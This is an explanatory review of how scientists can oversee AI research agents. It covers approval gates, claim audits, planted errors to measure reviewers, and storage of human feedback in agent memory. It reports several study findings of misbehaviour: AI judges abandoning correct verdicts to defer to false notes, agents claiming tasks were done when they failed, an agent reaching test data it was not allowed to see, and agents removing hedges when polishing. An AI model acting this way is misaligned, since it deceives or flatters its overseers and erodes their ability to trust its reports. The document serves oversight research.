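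Using invented data, the developers also asked the models to make cautious paragraphs "more polished and compelling". All 45 revisions made without the rules overstated the evidence in some way, for example by removing a hedge, and so did about 60% of those made with the rules. So if the agent polishes the paper after the biologist approves a claim, she needs to approve the final wording as well.

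### Connecting each claim to its evidence

An approver can check a claim more easily if the software has kept the sources, code and results behind it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents XCientist, a system built to do this. It records the passages behind each idea and the changes to each design. Before a stage starts, the system specifies which comparisons the agents must run and which files they must produce. Separate agents check the output before the work moves on.

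The researchers audited the connections between a source and an idea, between the idea and the code that ran, and between the experiment and the final claim. They call an unresolved mismatch in any of these *claim drift*. In one early version of a traffic forecasting model, the code did not match the idea. The plan was to add corrections to an existing model's predictions, but the agent had replaced the existing model altogether. Later versions restored it.

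Across three projects, XCientist's audit drift rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% and was lower than the rates of three rival systems in every comparison. The rate includes both confirmed mismatches and claims the auditors couldn't verify, but readers can total each separately from the published counts.

| System | Records checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCientist | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7%) |
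| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) |

XCientist was level with EvoScientist on confirmed mismatches. Its clear advantage was that an auditor could usually find the evidence. When GPT-6 Astra searched further for the missing evidence, it found mismatches in one of XCientist's 26 unverifiable records and in 34 of the other systems' 172, so real errors may go unnoticed when records are poor. These judgments aren't very stable, though. When people reviewed 20 of the automated labels with access to more evidence, they kept only 14.

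The developers audited their own system, and the systems in the audit had made different claims. The audit also didn't test an approver, and someone still has to do the checking that good records make possible.

### Reserving people for the claims that matter

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes three levels of review for when agents produce more than people can read. Software would check everything for consistency and basic statistical problems. People would inspect a random sample and anything the software flags, and they would fully review high-stakes claims. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter supervision there.

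Mo reports no test of the scheme, but we can calculate how many errors a random sample would catch. In her example, an agent suggests 10,000 variants of a chemical compound. If 1% of the suggestions rest on a quirk of the dataset, a reviewer who inspects 100 at random has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing at least one bad suggestion. Even a perfect reviewer would find, on average, only one of the 100 bad ones. Sampling is therefore more useful for estimating how often an agent is wrong than for catching individual errors.

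The scheme also depends on knowing which claims have high stakes. The biologist's survival finding might look routine in an exploratory analysis and become important only when someone proposes a clinical trial based on it. A sensible rule would require a full review whenever a claim enters a paper or another project starts to rely on it. Mo acknowledges other drawbacks, including bottlenecks and record-keeping that small research groups may find hard to manage.

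### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

A laboratory could measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as experimenters do to study people in general. It would add findings it knows to be false, and others it knows to be true, to the ordinary queue. The share of the false findings that a reviewer rejects gives the detection rate *d*, and the share of the true findings rejected gives the false rejection rate *f*.

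With those two numbers, the laboratory can also estimate how often the agent is wrong. If a share *e* of the agent's real findings is wrong, the reviewer will reject a share *r* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f* of them, so

*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the biologist rejects 14 of 20 planted errors and 1 of 20 sound findings, so that *d* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.05. If she rejects 20% of the agent's real findings, then *e* is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%, and about 9% of the findings she approves are wrong.

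The estimate is rough, because someone who catches 14 of 20 errors could plausibly have a true detection rate from 48% to 85%. More planted errors would narrow the range, but reviewing even these 40 cases would take most of a year at one a week.

The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. The crowdworkers who checked emissions tables caught most slips but missed most rule errors, so a laboratory that planted only wrong digits could badly overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Altering a number on a screen is easy, but to imitate the two-hospital problem, someone has to build a dataset with a misleading difference and have the agent analyse it.

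A false finding could do harm if it spread, unlike Anthropic's fake prompts, so the software has to tell the reviewer that it is fake right after the decision and keep it out of the draft and the agent's memory. Reviewers who know that some findings are fake might read more carefully, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of this with scientists.

### Giving the check to another AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, with no decline over a session. In science, an AI reviewer can at least do work that people skip. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that finds the papers a manuscript cites, locates the relevant passages and judges whether they support each claim. It takes a median of 11 minutes per manuscript, and the human reviewer makes the final decision.

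On 145 pairs of claims and references from eight manuscripts, the tool's verdict matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool rated a claim partially supported and the annotator rated it supported. The tool found the full text of 86% of the references in computer science but only 35% in biomedicine, where many of the missing papers were behind paywalls. A biologist whose draft cited 40 papers might therefore still have to look up 26 herself.

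An AI reviewer can also change its verdict to match someone else's opinion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied four models that judged whether another agent had completed a task. The models could run code, query databases and read the full record of the agent's work. Each model judged each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the judgments with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

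The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. One judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database as instructed, but still marked the task as failed. Even a note whose writer admitted only skimming the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten. In 67–75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Asking such a judge to investigate further may not help, since the Claude models changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations.

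On four of the five sets of tasks, the notes more often caused sound work to be rejected than flawed work to be approved. An approver who tells an AI reviewer "I have doubts about this one" may therefore lead it to reject a true finding.

When a note contradicted a verdict by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced how often the model abandoned a correct verdict, from 18% to 5%. It also reduced how often the model corrected a wrong one, from 30% to 12%. The net effect depends on how often the model is right before it sees a note. If it is right on about 80 of 100 tasks and a note contradicts every verdict, it ends up right on about 72 without the instruction and 78 with it. The researchers knew what kind of note they were defending against, so the instruction may work less well elsewhere.

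The simplest precaution is to have the AI reviewer finish before it sees anyone's verdict, and to have the biologist record hers before she sees the AI's. This won't help if the AI reviewer and the agent make the same mistakes. Mo objects more generally that if we can't trust AI-generated science without checking it, we can't trust an AI-generated check without checking that too. The objection is right about a model's opinion, but it matters less when the reviewer produces a test that someone can run. Ding and colleagues cite an early example of relying on a model's opinion. In 2023, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Today's models are much better, but it is still odd to have an agent review its own finding.

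### What the biologist's gate would display

Suppose the dataset covers 400 tumours. The gate would open with a screen that leaves out the finding:

> **Question:** Which genes predict how long patients live after diagnosis?
>
> **Patients:** 250 from Hospital A, of whom 60 died within five years; 150 from Hospital B, of whom 75 died within five years.
>
> **Recorded but not used in the analysis:** hospital, measuring equipment, year of collection.
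>
> **Before you continue:** What could produce a false link between a gene and survival here? Which analyses would rule it out?

Software can list the unused columns by comparing the sample sheet with the code, so nobody needs to have foreseen the problem. The biologist would see that death was about twice as common at one hospital and that the agent had ignored both hospital and equipment. After she answered, a second screen would show the finding. All the figures are invented.

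| Item | What the screen displays |
|---|---|
| Claim | In these patients, high activity of the gene went with earlier death |
| Status | Inference from one dataset, with no test in other patients |
| All patients together | Death rate 1.9 times as high with high activity |
| Each hospital separately | 1.1 times as high at Hospital A, 1.2 times at Hospital B |
| What the agent tried | 20,000 genes and 20 ways of grouping the patients, with links to the 19 it discarded |
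| Chance comparison | Survival times shuffled within each hospital: 640 of 1,000 searches found a link at least as strong |
| Assumption to confirm | The two hospitals' measurements are comparable |
| Missing | Information on treatment |
| Code | The lines that define survival, exclude patients and combine the hospitals |

A fixed program should fill in this screen, because an agent could leave out rows that weaken its claim. The biologist could open the agent's paragraph of interpretation with one click. From these figures, the biologist could see within seconds that the link almost disappears when each hospital is looked at separately, and that a search of shuffled data usually finds a link just as strong.

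The last screen would ask for her decision:

> - Reject, and give the reason.
> - Request another analysis.
> - Keep as a lead to test in new patients.
> - Accept for the draft, in exactly this wording.
>
> **What did you check?** Hospital results / discarded analyses / code / data from other patients / none of these

A separate AI reviewer would have run its own tests by the time the approver answered. She would see its report after answering and could then change her mind. The software would keep both answers. If the agent later changed the wording of the claim, the software would ask for her approval again.

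Nobody has tested this display. Experiments on checks that take little effort and on source passages provide reasonable evidence for showing the approver the hospital results and the relevant code. The evidence for the opening question is weaker. The approver would also need far longer than the half minute a signature takes, so it would make sense to reserve the full version for findings that are going into a paper. The computer would also have to run the agent's search a thousand times.

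The gate would also fail if the sample sheet didn't record which hospital each tumour came from. The list would have no hospital column, the software couldn't split the results by hospital, and every row on the screen could look fine. To catch the problem, the biologist would have to know the samples' history or test the gene in patients from somewhere else.

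## How a person's feedback is stored in an agent's memory

Suppose the laboratory prepared the biologist's 400 tumour samples in eight batches of 50, and she rejects the survival finding with the comment "exclude batch 3, it was contaminated". The agent should exclude that batch now, and again next month when she asks a different question about the same tumours. Whether it does depends on how the software handles her comment.

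A person's feedback usually doesn't change the language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that its behaviour depends on. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose memory system for agents, built at Huawei. The paper mentions methods that write new information into a model's weights, but these often need extra training or a particular type of model. The Huawei system, like many others, stores text outside the model instead.

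The biologist can read, correct or delete stored text, which she can't do with a model's weights. But the stored comment about batch 3 can affect the model's output only if it's in the prompt. The software can fail at any stage of getting it there: capturing the comment, rewriting it as a lesson (as it often does), storing it, retrieving it at the right moment or inserting it into the prompt.

### Capturing the comment

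DiscoveryAgent and Denario both give the model the person's exact words. When a scientist using DiscoveryAgent chooses the next hypothesis, the software saves it with its justification, any analysis plan and the scientist's comments. According to Queen and colleagues, it then puts all of this into the first query to the director, the agent that runs the round, with an instruction to take the comments into account. The text stays in the director's conversation for the rest of the round. In Denario, the biologist can type the exclusion straight into a file that the next module will read.

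People seldom label their feedback in conversation. The biologist might write "that can't be right, batch 3 was contaminated" while discussing a chart, without thinking about the agent's memory. MindMemOS therefore separates two kinds of correction. She gives *explicit feedback* to the memory system, for example by asking it to correct a record that lists all eight batches as usable. She gives *implicit feedback* to the agent while it works, and the software later searches the recent conversation for it.

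Searching a conversation for implicit feedback can save comments that would otherwise be lost when the session ends. But the software has to infer that a remark was a correction and work out what it corrected. If the biologist removes batch 3 from the spreadsheet without telling the agent, the conversation contains no record of the correction.

### Rewriting it as a lesson

Feedback needs some rewriting when it is stored, because a phrase like "batch 3" means nothing without the name of the dataset. But small changes in wording can produce very different instructions.

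| Stored text | Likely effect later |
|---|---|
| "In the tumour dataset, exclude batch 3: the samples were contaminated" | The agent leaves out the right samples and knows why |
| "Exclude batch 3" | The agent may drop a sound batch 3 from another dataset |
| "Exclude contaminated-looking batches" | The agent decides for itself which batches to drop |
| "The user prefers clean data" | The agent may do anything or nothing |

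The third version is the most dangerous because it lets the agent drop any batch it finds suspicious. The biologist's comment allowed only one analysis, on the seven remaining batches. With eight batches, the agent can choose among 255 combinations (2^8 − 1), and some of them may produce a significant result by chance.

Losing the reason also does harm, though more slowly. If the laboratory later prepares batch 3 again from fresh tissue, an agent that knows about the contamination can see that the exclusion may no longer apply. The reason also helps the agent judge which analyses the exclusion should cover. Contamination might spoil the gene measurements but not the patients' ages, so a study of age at diagnosis could still include those patients.

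To limit this kind of stretching, MindMemOS classifies each implicit correction as applying to the current task only, to a particular kind of situation, or generally. The software doesn't store the first kind as a lasting memory, and it stores the second with conditions on when to use it. The batch 3 comment belongs in the second group, since it should apply whenever anyone analyses this dataset. If the software puts it in the first group, the agent will include the contaminated samples again next month. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the classification is right.

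In one worked example, a user had said that tea with one friend would be a relief and that a big dinner felt impossible. From remarks like these, the software stored a general preference for low-pressure plans that are easy to leave. It also stored a note on how to explain this to friends, to be used only in that situation. Before it had these memories, the model was asked which invitation the user would accept, and it wrongly chose an afternoon of board games with a small group. With the memories, it correctly chose thrift shopping and coffee with one person.

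Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single case doesn't establish an average gain. The case also suits generalisation unusually well, because someone who finds one big dinner exhausting will probably find the next one exhausting too. By contrast, contamination in batch 3 is no reason to suspect batch 4.

*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSci, a research system from Peking University that collects users' corrections alongside experimental results and reviews, and looks for recurring patterns. It proposes a change to one of its *skills*, which are written procedures for the agents' steps and checks, only when the evidence is stable enough. The system keeps these changes as versions.

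One comment about batch 3 doesn't establish a pattern, but if users had to remove bad samples in several projects, AutoSci might add a step telling agents to read the laboratory's contamination records before any analysis. That would be a good lesson because agents would check evidence instead of judging by appearance. But the step wouldn't include the fact about batch 3, so the software would have to store that separately. Qian and colleagues tested AutoSci on two projects, one on speeding up graphics-processor code and one on drug discovery, but didn't measure whether a correction in one project improved a later one.

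### Keeping it in storage

DiscoveryAgent clears the director's conversation at the end of each round. A memory of findings carries over, and three agents update it from the round's report. The first merges the report into the existing memory, the second marks passages that could be shortened and rates the risk of losing detail, and the third makes only the low-risk cuts.

This procedure is careful, but it starts from the report, not the scientist's comments. If the report mentions that batch 3 was left out because of contamination, the next round's director will read that. If it gives only the number of tumours analysed, 350, the director can't tell which 50 are missing or why. The economist who worked with DiscoveryAgent had to keep correcting its causal claims between rounds. This may be because the comments were lost when each round ended, or because the model tended to make causal claims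 regardless of feedback.

Memory systems also clean up stored records. MindMemOS has an offline process called *dreaming*, which merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and archives records it classifies as out of date. In tests with two small OpenAI models, it archived about a fifth of the active records.

One example from those tests shows the risk. Two records disagreed about what the manga artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for. One listed *Rurouni Kenshin*, which he created, and the other listed *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon he had nothing to do with. The software archived the true record because the false one had arrived later. This was correct under the benchmark's rules, since it tests whether a system can replace old facts with new ones.

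The latest record is usually the best guide to what a person wants, but it isn't a good guide to what is true. If an agent later wrote a summary stating that all eight batches passed quality control, a system that always prefers the newer record would archive the biologist's warning. MindMemOS avoids destructive changes when the order of events is unclear, but that safeguard wouldn't apply here because the order would be clear. A better rule would consider who supplied each record and what evidence they had.

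AutoSci checks records before they enter its memory. A program checks their format, and a separate reviewer agent checks whether they have supporting evidence and agree with what is already stored. Each record gets a pass, a warning or a block, and blocked records stay in quarantine until the problem is resolved. This should keep out many false findings, but it could also keep out good corrections, because a correction contradicts what is already stored and may come without evidence, as the biologist's comment did.

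### Getting it back into a prompt

A large memory won't fit in a prompt, so the software has to choose which records to include. MindMemOS ranks records by the words they share with the request and by similarity of meaning. If the biologist asks next month whether gene activity differs between smokers and non-smokers, a record about contamination in batch 3 may rank too low to be included. MindMemOS can also follow links from a subject to the records about it, so a warning filed under the dataset's name would have a better chance of appearing whenever she uses that dataset. DiscoveryAgent avoids the choice by giving the director the accumulated memory of findings at the start of every round.

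The comment also has to reach the agent that does the work. DiscoveryAgent's coding agent starts each of the director's requests with no memory of the conversation. If the director asks it to "refit the survival model" without mentioning the exclusion, it may load all eight batches. Something similar could happen in Denario. *The Denario project* explains that some of the system's modules break a task into subtasks and assign an agent to each, so the subtask that loads the data has to include the exclusion.

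When a long round makes the director's conversation too long, the software replaces the earlier turns with a summary. Queen and colleagues write that this summary preserves the hypothesis, the results so far and the remaining steps. They don't list the scientist's comments, which are among the first text to be summarised because they came at the start. The biologist could protect the exclusion by writing it into the hypothesis: "In the seven uncontaminated batches, high activity of the gene predicts earlier death."

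Code is probably the most reliable place to store the comment that batch 3 is contaminated. A line in the data-loading script that removes the batch, with a note giving the reason, works even if no later prompt mentions the contamination. DiscoveryAgent's coding agent keeps notes on the existing code, which should help later sessions find and reuse the script. This only works for comments that a program can carry out. An instruction such as "avoid causal language" has to be included in the prompt every time, and the model may still not follow it.

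### What an acceptance is stored as

A comment at least contains words. A click on "accept" doesn't, so the software has to supply the meaning, and there are at least three possibilities:

- **"Proceed."** The agent may take the next step. This permission should expire once the step is done.
- **"This is true."** The finding is a fact that later work can build on. This should require evidence, and should last only until better evidence contradicts it.
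- **"Do more like this."** The work is a good example to imitate. This is a judgement about method or taste, and may hold even if the finding turns out to be false.

Suppose the biologist accepts the survival finding, meaning "proceed", because she thinks it is worth testing in other patients. If the software stores her approval as "this is true", an agent on next year's project may look for drugs that block the gene before anyone has tested the finding. If it stores "do more like this", the agent may repeat the method on other tumours, including the mistake of pooling data from two hospitals.

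Earlier, a reviewer who caught only 15% of false claims, working with an agent that was right 80% of the time, ended up with approved claims that were 82% true. If the software stores each of those approvals as a fact and a later project relies on five of them, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.82^5 ≈ 63%

If a reviewer catches 70% of false claims, 93% of approved claims are true, and the chance that at least one of a project's five approved claims is false falls to about 30%. The 30% figure assumes that errors are independent. If several false claims come from the same contaminated batch, fewer projects will be affected, but each affected project may have several false claims among its five.

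Rejections are ambiguous too. If the biologist turns down a sound finding because she would rather study relapse, and the software stores the finding as false, a later agent may rely on that error even though nobody said the finding was false.

The questions agents ask add to the problem. In the experiment where an agent had to ask before every action, Emami and colleagues used language models to sort the 92 questions by the kind of feedback requested. About 71% were requests for an evaluation of the work, 25% for guidance and 4% for a correction. "Looks good" is a natural answer to a request for evaluation, and it could mean any of the three things above.

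AutoSci partly separates these meanings by giving each idea a status. An idea starts as proposed, moves to testing, and can then become tested, validated or failed. A person can therefore approve an idea for testing without marking it as true. Validated ideas feed into the long-term memory that later projects draw on, so an idea should become validated only when an experiment supports it, never just because a person approved it.

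For the biologist's decision, a useful record would keep the meanings apart:

> The decision is to test the claim in new patients, and the claim is still unconfirmed. The approver checked the results for each hospital but not the code. This analysis is not to be used as a model for other analyses.

### Inspecting, undoing and tracing

The four systems give the biologist different ways to find out what became of her feedback.

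| System | What she can inspect | How she can undo a change | What she can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | Her saved comments, and each round's report before and after it enters memory | Restore an earlier checkpoint | A claim back to the query and version of the code behind it |
| Denario | Text files passed between modules | Edit the file again before resuming | What went into and came out of each module |
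| MindMemOS | Stored records and versions of skills | Ask for a correction in ordinary language, or restore an earlier skill | A merged record back to its sources, and a run back to the skill version it used |
| AutoSci | Pages of text, with the status of each idea | Go back to an earlier version of a skill | Links between ideas, experiments and papers |

The biologist can search both of DiscoveryAgent's paired reports for "batch 3" to see whether the warning was missing from the report or disappeared when the agents merged it into memory.

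Correcting a record doesn't correct the analyses that have already used it. Suppose she learns that the contaminated batch was number 5. She can change the record in a few seconds, but every analysis since her comment has left out 50 good samples and included 50 bad ones. The findings from those analyses may be stored as separate records with no reference to batches. To find them, she needs links from each result back to the data and instructions that produced it.

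Queen and colleagues had to make this kind of repair. Audit agents discovered that the system had gained access to test data it wasn't supposed to see during the development of a model for predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers identified the round where this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions and reran the affected work. Restoring a checkpoint is thorough, but it also undoes any good work that came later.

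People miss many errors even with a complete record. Queen and colleagues planted 36 errors in an agent-written paper and gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to find them. The four who had the full record and an audit agent found 3.5 errors each on average, about a tenth of the total, while the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The second group wasn't allowed to use AI tools, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the record. The biologist might do better, since she knows which batch to look for.

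## Experiments on what stored feedback does to later work

Once a comment or an approval reaches an agent's prompt, the agent may follow it, ignore it or apply it to the wrong case. Researchers can measure this by giving otherwise identical agents different memories and the same tasks. Most of these experiments store records of the agent's earlier work, or lessons that a model wrote from those records, rather than a person's comments. They use tasks that a program can grade, such as shopping on a simulated website.

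### Copying earlier answers

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the software found one to four similar earlier tasks and put them in the prompt, along with the agent's answers.

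Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved ones, and how similar the new answer was to the stored answers. As the memory filled up, the software found closer matches and the agents' answers became more like the stored ones, a pattern the researchers call *experience-following*. The correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers.

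Changing the contents of the memory gives better evidence. The researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved tasks but replaced its stored answers with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the software stored every answer, the gap between the two versions widened as the agent worked through more tasks. This would happen if the agent copied an error, stored the result and later copied that too. In another test, they put errors into the agent's initial memory and stored nothing afterwards, and its performance still dropped sharply within 500 tasks.

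They also compared four rules for what to store. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right.

| What the software added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

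The last rule, which Xiong and colleagues call human evaluation, used a simulated reviewer who is always right instead of real people. This row is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a real approver would achieve.

The third row shows that a poor reviewer can still help. With that rule, the hospital agent got about 750 of 2,392 tasks right, but the model let about 1,780 answers into memory, so at least 1,000 of them were wrong. The model therefore rejected at most 37% of the wrong answers. Even so, the agent got almost twice as many tasks right as it did when the software added nothing. The driving agent, however, did worse with the model's selection than with no additions.

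### Records and the lessons drawn from them

A record describes what happened in one task, while a lesson is a general rule that a model infers from such records. If the software turned the biologist's remark about batch 3 into "exclude contaminated-looking batches", that would be a lesson. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents should keep lessons at all. Three models did simulated household, shopping and science tasks, updating their memories over ten rounds, and the researchers tested them on separate tasks.

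On average across the nine combinations of model and task set, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time with retrieved records, 49.0% with retrieved lessons, and 49.3% with both. A fourth design, which succeeded 59.9% of the time, stored only the records. For each task, it either used them directly or had the model write new guidance from them, then discarded that guidance afterwards.

The fourth design also learned from past results which kind of guidance to write, so discarding the guidance may not explain its whole lead. A closer comparison varied whether the agent kept the guidance for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

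Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. For example, an agent might store the rule "batch 3 is always contaminated" and drop the third batch from every dataset for months. If a biologist then deletes the rule, the records still show the agent dropping batch 3, and a model that extracts patterns from them could write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*.

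Their evidence for it is only a correlation. They flagged lessons that were associated with lower success, then looked at the lessons that models later inferred from work done under the flagged ones. In most of six settings, these later lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could cause both the low success and the poor lessons, and the researchers don't have the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gap is.

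Another experiment tested the immediate effect of wrong instructions. A separate model, GPT-5.5, wrote pairs of procedures, one correct and one incorrect, for 30 tasks that involved operating apps. The agent completed about seven tasks with no procedures, 12 with the correct ones and six with the incorrect ones. The correct procedures clearly helped, but the agent completed only about one task fewer with the incorrect procedures than with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

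### Lessons from bad luck

If the biologist wrongly rejects a finding from a good method, the agent may store a lesson to avoid that method. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied a similar problem using tools that sometimes fail by chance.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that did the same job. In one task, the better tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. A scripted agent then used the better tool, and the tool failed. That failure hardly matters, because it lowers the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8% (202 of 241), still well above the other tool's 60.4%. A model then wrote a lesson from the failed run. A new session of the same model received the full record, the result of the last run, and the lesson, then chose a tool for the next run.

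Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when it had the lesson and 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. In both cases, it had information about the failure. The lesson contained no information about the tools beyond what the model already had access to.

The average covers large differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after such a failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39.1% of the time. The effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where failures were described in the record as independent one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, where the choice was more defensible because a model might reasonably have suspected that the tool had just broken.

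Nakayashiki also ran the opposite case, in which the worse tool happened to work. This is more like a wrongly approved finding, because a bad decision gets a good result. The lesson made almost no difference: the model chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This is only partly reassuring, because the model could see hundreds of earlier runs in which the worse tool had done badly, while the biologist's agent has no record of how often pooling two hospitals' data gives a false result.

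Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the harm. One version told the model to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome, which lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Another used the same instructions after successes and failures and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither version clearly helped every affected model. The experiment included only chance failures, so these instructions might make agents ignore failures they should learn from.

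### Advice that has gone out of date

A stored comment can also be right when someone makes it and wrong later, for example if the laboratory prepares batch 3 again from fresh tissue. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested how agents handle such changes, using a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. After an agent completed a task successfully, the researchers changed one detail of the service without announcing it and gave the agent a similar task.

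In some of the tests, the user stated a fact about the service in the first request, such as that priority 4 was the highest. After the change, priority 1 was the highest. The documentation gave only the range of priorities, 1 to 4. This resembles the batch 3 case because in both, a user tells the agent something true that later becomes false.

Agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, relying on their own assumptions about what the numbers meant. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded. Those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time, so they would have done better with no memory. In 92% of their failures, they told the user that the task was done.

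Agents with experience rarely checked whether it was still valid. In other tests, the documentation contained the answer, but at most 6% of experienced agents searched it before making a change. With outdated experience, agents succeeded 26–49% of the time, depending on the kind of change, compared with 88–100% for newcomers. More experience made this worse. In one set of tests, the success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

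The form of the memory mattered too. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points compared with valid experience when the earlier task was still in the conversation, and by 20–30 points when the agent had only its notes or a saved script. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, though Xu and colleagues didn't test why.

Several obvious remedies did little:

| What the researchers added | Success when the documentation had the answer | Success when it didn't |
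|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| An instruction beside the new request to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to read back the saved entry and fix any mismatch | 91% | 69% |

Telling agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. Moving the instruction to read the documentation from beside the request to the agent's standing instructions lowered success to 29%. Reading back the result was the only remedy that worked well with poor documentation, and it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

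One result suggests that approvals are better stored with a record of how the work was checked. The researchers replaced the agent's first task with a history they had written, in which the agent made a change and then read it back to confirm it. After the service changed, agents given this history copied the check along with the outdated method. 84% of them checked their own work, compared with 30% of agents that had done the first task themselves, and their success rate was 88% instead of 46%.

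If the biologist's agent stored the comparison of the two hospitals along with the finding, a later agent might repeat the comparison. But that is a guess based on experiments with calendars and task lists. A scientific check is harder to copy than reading back an entry, because the agent has to work out the equivalent check for new data.

### Checking lessons before storing them

One lesson can decide whether an agent succeeds. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that compares several attempts at the same task before it writes a lesson. In one example, an agent had to create a project on GitLab, a code-sharing site, and add two people to it. Only one of eight attempts succeeded. The project's front page had an "Invite team members" link that led to the documentation instead of the page for adding members.

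Hippo stored a lesson that explained this. On four tasks, agents without memory failed all eight attempts at each, and agents with the lesson succeeded every time. The tasks were nearly the same, and the researchers chose this example to illustrate their system. If agents followed a wrong lesson as faithfully, it could presumably do as much harm, so it makes sense to check lessons before storing them.

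Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. They were worried about agents that explain away their own mistakes. For example, a customer-service agent might try to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system refuses the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to try the same steps, including the forbidden payment, in a different order.

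In the Execute–Distill–Verify method, two agents running on different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons. The two agents then review each lesson separately, and the software stores it only if both approve. The researchers tested several storage rules on the same set of proposed lessons, using human judgments of which lessons were correct.

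| Rule for storing a lesson | Stored lessons that were correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| First reviewer approves | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Second reviewer approves | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Both approve | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

The last row applies the approval formula. If 80% of lessons are correct, and reviewers together reject 88% of wrong lessons and 18% of correct ones, then 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.024), or 96.5%, of the stored lessons are correct.

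The two reviewers seem to have missed mostly different errors. The first missed 40% of the wrong lessons, the second missed 32%, and 12% got past both. If their mistakes were independent, both would have missed 12.8% (0.40 × 0.32). If they shared blind spots, both could have missed as many as 32%, so this result may depend on the reviewers running on different models. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons they tested, so it's hard to say how precise these percentages are.

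Cleaner memory only slightly improved success on simulated customer service tasks for a shop, from 87.1% without the review to 88.6% with it. Wang and colleagues found a larger gain on shopping tasks, from 38.7% to 46.0%, when GPT-5.5 screened lessons before storage. But when they added the screened lessons to the design that normally stored no lessons, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a lesson that passes review can still be unhelpful in a later task.

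A reviewer also needs to check how the agent got its answer. Hippo uses a model to judge both the result and the reasoning. When Song and colleagues replaced this judgment with a simple label of success or failure, the success rate fell by between 1.8% and 8.5% on five websites. Some tasks had "N/A" as the right answer, so an agent that gave up searching could be marked correct. The software then stored its poor search as a good example. A simple yes from the biologist could also cause poor work to be stored as a good example.

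### Correcting a bad lesson or deleting it

Zhu and colleagues also tested what to do about a bad stored lesson. They picked customer-service tasks for which the software retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong, then ran the tasks 60 times with the lesson left in place, 60 times with it deleted and 60 times with the mistake corrected.

| What happened to the lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
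|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Deleted | 18 of 60 (30%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Corrected | 12 of 60 (20%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

Correcting the lesson did better than deleting it, but the difference between 18 and 12 runs could easily be due to chance. The improvement over leaving the lesson in place is much more convincing. The researchers selected these cases because a bad lesson was sure to appear, so the figures don't show how much harm bad lessons do in general.

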